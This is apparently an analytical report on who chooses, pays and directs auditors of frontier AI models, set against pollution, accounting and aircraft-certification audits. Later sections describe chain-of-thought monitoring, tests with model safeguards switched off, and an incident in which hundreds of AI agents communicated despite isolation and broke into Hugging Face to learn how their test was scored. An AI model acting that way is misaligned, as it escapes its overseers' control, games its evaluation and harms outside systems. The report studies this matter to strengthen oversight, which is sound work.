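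Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump argued for self-policing partly because the models are so complex that outsiders can hardly examine them. France had a similar problem with its schools before 1835 and solved it by building up its own inspectorate.

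Some officials think the accord has legal force through securities law. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Scott Kupor, a leader of the government's AI task force, and others believe outside audits and direct reporting to boards have securities-law implications severe enough to rival traditional government oversight. Their reasoning is presumably that directors risk a lawsuit if they hide from investors a problem that an auditor has reported to the board. A company with public shareholders would take that risk seriously. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company that disclosed a failed audit and released the model anyway might not break it.

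### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines set then. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and none sets a deadline for completing an audit.

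Oddly, these auditors may start work a month before the standards are due, though an auditor normally measures a company against an existing standard. They could use the time to warn that a draft is too weak, which would be useful, but an auditor who helps write a standard will later be judging partly their own work. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect. By then the auditor may have examined very little, so the first reviews will probably rest on what the company's own staff tell the directors.

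The auditor's job also changed slightly between the two texts. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model means watching what it does, perhaps continuously, whereas assessing controls can take a few weeks of reading documents and interviewing staff. The difference may only be loose drafting, but a company could choose the cheaper interpretation, and nobody outside the company has the authority to correct that choice.

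### The task force and the ten-person board

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for the accord within the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the members also include the vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI chief.

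The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the study's three subjects. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks to the government.

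The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. They did not name a penalty, but some of them run agencies with their own powers. Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive the public, which might include a developer that promised to hire an independent auditor and then hired one that deferred to it. The case would be uncertain because the accord does not define independence.

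The task force is also close to the industry. Kupor spent much of his career in Silicon Valley and expects the group to stay in close touch with the AI companies. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual gifts to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports the president. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave it a combined $25 million that year, according to federal election records reported by The Straits Times. An overseer with these ties would struggle to meet the independence standard in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though none of this proves that anyone bought lenient treatment.

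On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a board of ten people to police the safety of AI tools. He named no candidates then and appears to have named none since. The board may not be the same body as the task force, because he described the board separately from the official he was about to appoint to lead AI policy. If he creates the board, the first question will be whether any of its members work for a developer or invest in one.

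### The American government's own testers

The US government also tests models, through a small division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release. The consultancy EY notes that the administration announced the agreements on 5 May 2026, about a month before Trump signed an executive order that set up a wider review.

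Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that under the order, developers may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the government cannot approve or block a launch. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day window. According to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing that version after objections from industry and from Sacks. Curi reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

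Here the developer does not choose or pay the testers, and government staff can pick the tests. The developer still controls access, because it can decline to take part, and the outcome, because it can release the model whatever the testers find. The move from 90 days to 30 also suggests that a developer excluded from the testing body can still influence the terms of the test by lobbying the testers' superiors.

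CAISSI is in a weak position to resist such pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its budget is $10 million a year. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months, leaving the head of its parent institute to fill in. It has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. But not all developers want CAISSI to be weak. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has urged the government to give it more money and support.

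Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials now also report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Kratsios attended the 3 December meeting with the companies, and Cairncross helps run the working group on the accord. The people who negotiate with developers would therefore also supervise the people who test the developers' models. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others hope the move will bring the centre attention and money, and it well might. French primary inspectors also had good access and expertise, but the education minister controlled their careers.

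### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up the first government body for testing frontier models in 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the science ministry, and has roughly eight times CAISSI's budget. The government pays its staff, who design many of their own tests. They also publish unwelcome results, such as the institute's December 2026 report that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network.

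The institute is not a regulator, and no law requires developers to give it a model before release or to delay the release if a test goes badly. Developers cooperate partly because the institute finds flaws they want to fix and partly because refusing would look bad. Some have given it versions with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers never see.

This arrangement resembles the English school settlement of 1840 more than anything in France, except that an archbishop could only reject inspectors one at a time, while a developer could stop cooperating with the whole institute. Doing so would damage its reputation, and so far the leading companies have chosen to keep cooperating. But the institute's staff know that their access is voluntary, and they probably sometimes think about this when they settle the terms of a test or word a report.

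### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can trigger such an investigation.

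The Commission chooses the evaluators, who can be its own staff or independent experts it appoints. Article 68 requires the experts on the panel to be independent of every AI provider. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

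A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the fixed fines in the French school laws, the percentage-based maximum rises with the company's turnover.

These powers are a fallback, though, and developers arrange most of the testing themselves. The details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

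Signatories promise to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code's example of a proper search is a public call for applications that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

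The developer runs the search for evaluators and decides who qualifies, so it might benefit from searching badly. The Goblet law's delay in replacing nuns had a similar weakness, but Parliament had at least given the departments a deadline for opening their training colleges. The code does not set a date after which developers can no longer use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse, but the Commission can ask a company to show how hard it looked.

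The code's commitments are stronger after a model's release. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided the evaluators behave responsibly and follow the company's disclosure timetable. The company can therefore delay the publication of unfavorable findings, but it has promised not to suppress them.

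### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on frontier models, and neither law as enacted requires an outside audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

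A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly independent audits, and an early version of the present law would have required them from 2030. The law as passed mostly requires developers to be truthful about whatever they decide to do. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow that framework. That is a small sum for these companies, though a public finding that one of them had lied about safety could cost it far more.

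New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which already sends examiners into banks. The office could eventually become an inspectorate, but the Act as passed does not make it one.

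Private parties can also act on a bad result. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which voluntary auditors cannot do, but it usually comes after the damage.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing, and have evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block a risky training run, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

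This would greatly change two of the six answers. Developers would have a legal duty to give access, and a public authority could act on a bad result before the model was finished. If a regulator pays the evaluators inside the companies and can reassign them, they would be like the resident examiners whom American bank regulators station in large banks. If the company pays them, they would be closer to the Daughters of Charity's own visitors, who could be frank but reported to the order.

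Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Capture means that an overseer serves those it oversees, and critics of regulation often use the term for rules that big companies want because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The worry is fair, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a compulsory wait might help whichever company was ahead when the wait began. Desai, who wants stricter audits, also warns that they could become too expensive for smaller developers.

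The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and a revenue threshold like California's could spare small companies. The accord is at least as open to the charge, because it lets six large companies choose their auditors and work out the standards together, and Sacks sits on the task force responsible for it. Those who fear capture should ask who appoints the auditor and who can overrule the company, regardless of which company proposed the rule.

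### Designs from researchers and nonprofits

Researchers have proposed ways for developers to keep paying for audits without controlling them. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited examination of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company was trying to deceive them. Publishing an audit's level would help with the problem Desai raises, that a narrow audit can look like a broad one, because readers could see how much assurance a favourable verdict gave.

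*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The government would set the results that regulators must achieve and could withdraw a licence from one that was too lenient. Each developer would still choose and pay its regulator and could look for the most lenient one, so the scheme depends on the government noticing such leniency. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this design also comes partly from the industry it would regulate.

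*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on auditors who have no contract with the company they audit. Its proposals include a national system for reporting harm, so that auditors know where to look, and an oversight board to accredit them. A company could not dismiss these auditors, but they would need a legal right of access because developers are unlikely to open their systems to auditors they did not invite.

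The accounting profession is moving faster than legislators. Desai points to a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a firm's data controls with technical tests that auditors repeat every quarter. The offering could supply some of the trained auditors that the accord needs by the end of December. But certifying a business's AI agent is much easier than judging whether a new frontier model is safe to train or release.

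### Who may talk to the evaluator?

Outside evaluators learn a lot from a developer's staff, who know which tests went badly and which questions to ask. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers had a dispute over such contact. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking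 to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that August, so OpenAI's staff had good reasons to be in contact with it. Too little is public about what the three told METR, and what the company's rules allowed, to show whose account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a leak of its methods could help competitors or hackers. Auditors also have an interest in protecting secrets, since companies will show them less if secrets escape. But an evaluator that hears only what managers have cleared relies on the company to report its own faults. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in, and that the company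 ignored them.

On either account, OpenAI wrote the rules for talking to the evaluator, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. An employee who saw this might reasonably say less to the next evaluator, even if the company was entirely in the right. California's law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but probably not those who take the same concerns to a private evaluator such as METR. An audit contract could partly fill this gap by letting named employees speak to the auditor without a manager's approval and by sending disputes about confidential information to someone outside the company.

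### The six questions

In this table, "developer" means the company whose model is being examined. The row on the EU code covers the outside evaluations that signatories arrange before release. New York's part of the last row applies from January 2027.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sets the standard? | Who grants access? | Who may publish? | Who can act on a bad result? |
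|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer, presumably | Developer, with the other signatories | Developer | Depends on the contract | Developer's managers and board |
| US government review (CAISSI) | Government | Government | Government | Developer, voluntarily | Government, which has stopped publishing | Developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Government | Institute | Developer, voluntarily | Institute, within its agreements with developers | Developer |
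| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer, usually | Developer, within the code | Developer, as it has promised | Mainly the developer | Developer, then the Commission |
| European Commission evaluation | Commission | Commission | EU law and the Commission | Commission can demand it | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Commission |
| California and New York laws | Developer, if it uses one | Developer | Developer, in its published framework | Developer | Developer, which must disclose any outsider's role | Developer; the state, if the company breaks the law |

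## Does an inspected party's influence change what inspectors report?

The French laws can't show whether influence changes what inspectors report, because within a few years parliament changed who inspected schools, what the schools taught and who taught in them, and nobody went back to the same classrooms to check the inspectors' reports. Pollution control, accounting and aircraft certification offer better evidence, and each involves a different kind of influence. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. American accountants oversaw their own profession until 2002, when Congress limited them to two of the five seats on a new oversight board. Boeing employees did safety work on the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. The evidence that influence distorts reports is strongest where the inspected party pays the inspector and weakest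 where its profession holds seats on the oversight board.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The court tried to keep auditors honest. They needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

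These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors presumably skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

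The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment, in 2009 and 2010, on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- Each factory had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
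- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the reports of both groups of auditors with independent readings.

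Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a factory would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported nearly 85 per cent of readings within the limits, while the engineers found 56 per cent, so about 29 per cent of audit readings were false passes. The new rules reduced false passes by about 80 per cent, but some 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

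Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme, so a regulator that licenses reputable auditors but lets companies hire them may still get unreliable reports.

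About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. The effect shrank by almost half when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, though they think those readings were genuine because the factories had a history of violations.

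The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants whose emissions were many times the limit.

It is not known how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' choice of auditor, because the researchers applied the measures as a package. They had too few factories to test each measure separately, and they expected some to fail alone. A fixed fee would do little if factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling. The spot checks may have mattered as much as the auditors' independence, since an auditor who expects someone to repeat a reading has a reason to get it right,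 whoever is paying. The bonuses probably helped too, since reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped when the bonuses began, although the researchers did not randomise that change.

In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state, using software so that neither the factories nor officials could choose the auditor. The factories pay the auditors a fixed price. Similarly, English school boards after 1870 paid an auditor they could not choose. The experiment paid auditors from a central fund, so it did not test having factories pay, but that version would be easier to copy because the government doesn't have to find the money.

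### Accountants on the American audit board

American public companies also hire and pay their own auditors. In 2002 Congress kept that arrangement but changed who oversees the auditors. According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, the profession had regulated itself for more than 50 years, partly through peer review, in which accounting firms examined one another's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and can punish them.

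The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires that exactly two of the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board be current or former certified public accountants, so accountants never have a majority. If one of them chairs the board, that person must not have practised in the five years before joining it. All five members work full time, and none may take money from an accounting firm except fixed retirement payments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, appoints all of them, so the profession does not choose even the two accountants. The French bishops of 1850, by contrast, elected their representatives on the national education council.

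Researchers disagree about how well the board's inspections work. DeFond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. When inspectors found more faults in an accounting firm's audits of these controls, the firm went on to issue more negative opinions, to clients that deserved them, and to charge higher fees. According to the paper's introduction, both make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor. The board was therefore pushing firms to be stricter even though their clients could dismiss them for it.

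Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, tested whether the board's reports distinguished good auditors from poor ones, using measures such as whether clients later had to correct their accounts. In one version of the paper, the board's reports distinguished them but the profession's own peer reviews did not, which would support ending self-regulation. In another version, poor reports were associated with poor audits among the smaller firms, which the board inspects every three years, but the results conflicted for the larger firms it inspects every year.

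Clients seem to pay little attention to the reports. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied 483 of them and found that audit firms with negative reports did not lose market share, according to the finance magazine CFO. Clients may have trusted their auditors to improve, or they may have learned little from the reports.

Large accounting firms also inspect themselves. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that staff could often predict which audits their firm would inspect and that they put extra work into those, which made a favourable rating more likely. The clients' financial reporting improved somewhat in the year of the inspection, so the internal checks had some value, but they made the firm's ordinary work look better than it was. The engineers in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced.

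None of these studies tests the limit on how many board seats accountants may hold. Congress introduced that limit together with compulsory inspections and new penalties, and researchers have no comparable board with an accountant majority to study. The findings support inspection by a public body more than they support any particular number of seats.

The board's recent history also suggests that a limit on seats gives only modest protection. Appel (2025) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, fired the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, while Republicans in the House of Representatives were trying to dismantle the board. The Act requires good cause to remove a member early, but by early 2026 the SEC had removed four of the five, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). It had also cut members' pay deeply. The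 new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects. *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*, a commentary by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, describes the appointments as a shift towards industry-friendly priorities.

The rule on seats still applies. Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Solicits Candidates for Open PCAOB Seat* notes that in August 2026 the SEC restricted a vacancy to people who had never been certified accountants. That month the board was also preparing to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*), so it is too early to call it lenient. Whoever appoints a board's members can change its direction without giving the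 profession more seats.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers carry out some certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who do this work, but they are supposed to represent the FAA while they do it. The system saves the government from employing every specialist needed to certify a modern airliner.

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, Boeing's managers for a lack of transparency and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. It also found that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, which helped keep the FAA from examining the software more closely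 (quoted in Good Morning America).

The committee also found that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to give the agency important information. Business Jet Traveler describes a 2016 case in which one of them raised concerns with Boeing, which paid the employee's salary, but not with the FAA. Boeing did not change the design adequately. This failure differed from the one in Gujarat because the employee had noticed a possible problem and raised it.

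Boeing also influenced government staff. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA would not have prevented that by taking work back from Boeing's employees.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson had told Congress that the certification system was not broken, though he accepted that it could improve. But the Transportation Department's inspector general also investigated, and in 2021 the committee's leaders said that his findings matched theirs.

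In December 2020, Congress kept the FAA's system of delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees but reformed it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and forbids company managers from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. These changes address the conflict of interest, but Boeing still pays its employees who do this work and controls other aspects of their careers.

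The FAA had separately taken over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. In May 2025, the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its wider authority to do certification work. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that both had similar findings on production quality over eight months, and it returned the work on both aircraft to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

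The alternating weeks are the closest thing here to a test of delegation, and Boeing did well. But its staff knew that the FAA was comparing results, which gave them a reason to be careful. The comparison also covered only the final check on each aircraft. MCAS was a design flaw, so a 737 MAX built exactly to plan could still be dangerous. The FAA has delegated less of the work of approving designs. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said that it had done or directly reviewed significant work in safety-critical areas.

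Excluding Boeing from the final check did not ensure that inspectors caught every fault. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, more than four years after government inspectors took control of approving that model. An honest, independent inspector at the end of the production line may still miss a fault that workers covered up months earlier.

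### How far the results apply to AI

Influence through hiring and paying the auditor has the best evidence, because the only randomised comparison, from Gujarat, tested it. The Boeing inquiries show in detail how delegating work can keep information from a regulator, but not how often this happens across thousands of other delegated decisions. The accounting studies leave open whether giving a regulated profession two voting seats does harm, does good or makes no difference.

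Most AI developers that use outside auditors choose and pay them, as Gujarat's factories did. These auditors have the same incentive to please the client, but it may affect their work differently. The Gujarat auditors had to measure fixed pollutants in a fixed way, and the easiest way to please a factory was to invent a number. An AI evaluator who wants another contract could instead accept a narrow scope, run fewer difficult tests or describe a bad result gently. The Gujarat experiment did not measure these subtler forms of leniency.

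False reports would be harder to detect in AI audits than in pollution audits. Pollution has legal limits, and an engineer with the same equipment could repeat a reading ten days later. People agree much less on how to test whether a model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, or on how much risk is too much. Two honest evaluators might disagree because one had better tools or tried harder to get around the model's safeguards. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, they might settle on an easy test.

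Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors to draw from. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms each year, all certified to do the same routine job. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of time, but that also gives the auditor longer to grow close to the company.

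The FAA's comparison would be hard to copy for a similar reason. Boeing was building more than 40 nearly identical 737 MAX jets a month, which let the FAA compare its own checks with the company's many times. An AI developer releases a few major models a year, and each differs from the last, so a regulator would wait a long time to learn whether the developer's own staff were as strict as outsiders.

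Even an accurate audit may not change what a developer does. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and only the factories at real risk of this reduced their pollution. In the United States, no regulator can block a model's release on the grounds that an auditor found it unsafe. Making auditors more independent would probably give the public a truer account of the risks there, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect safer models unless a bad report also has consequences for the developer.

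## Can outsiders inspect a model without its developer's help?

The engineers in Gujarat could check a factory's chimney with their own equipment, but nobody can check a frontier AI model that way. Its developer usually keeps the weights private. These are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. The developer also holds the training records and internal logs, owns or rents the computers that run the model, and employs many of the people who understand it. If auditors can't do their job without the developer, keeping it off the audit body might only make the audits worse.

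The objection that outsiders need the developer's help is serious, but it combines four kinds of dependence. An auditor may need the developer for access to the model and its records, for expertise, for computing power, or for tools (the tests and the software that analyses their results). Some of this dependence can be ended by law and some with money.

A French inspector in 1882 hardly depended on the school. He could walk in, listen to a lesson and understand it because he had trained for the work. The head of a private school who turned him away faced a fine.

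### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product treats ordinary users | What the model could do without its safeguards, and everything about unreleased models |
| Version with safeguards off | The most harmful things the model can do | How well the safeguards would have stopped it |
| Visible reasoning | What the model was apparently trying to do | Any reasoning it did not write down |
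| Weights and internal activity | Signs of what the model computed but did not write | How training produced them, and often what they mean |
| Company records and staff | How the company trained the model, where it uses it, and what staff knew | Whatever nobody recorded or mentioned |

Anyone can buy access to the public interface, though a developer can close an account it dislikes. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer. The tester can find out by using a version with the safeguards off. Testing that version also shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, since a thief would have no reason to leave the safeguards on.

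Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, because an overseer can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that developers' design choices could destroy the opportunity. Companies often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so an auditor usually needs the developer's permission to read the original.

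Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal activity while it works, or train a copy further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough computers can examine those models without asking. For other models, auditors depend on the developer partly because it has chosen to keep the weights secret, often for good reasons, such as stopping criminals from getting them.

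### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about the Hugging Face break-in. It is probably the closest look outsiders have had at misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that work on long tasks by themselves. For it, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

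OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and original reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had been communicating, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how their cybersecurity test was scored. Nobody could have learned this from the public interface.

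The investigators answered seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, which also set the dates to cover. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer could shift some blame away from the model, but the question was fair, since the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be beaten in the intended way. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

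At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check how complete the larger collection was, the investigators took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The messages also came from OpenAI, so the check was not fully independent, but it was much better than taking the company's word, and other auditors could copy it.

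METR took no payment, but it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. In their private report, the investigators quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text.

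The investigators acknowledge a subtler pressure in a footnote. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they write that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they are more believable for admitting this. But English school inspectors had a similar reason to be tactful when an archbishop could end their appointment. OpenAI had this influence because it controlled access, even though it paid no fee.

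### Britain's test with the safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed less from OpenAI when it tested two of the company's models in the autumn of 2026. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. OpenAI only had to provide the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

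| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
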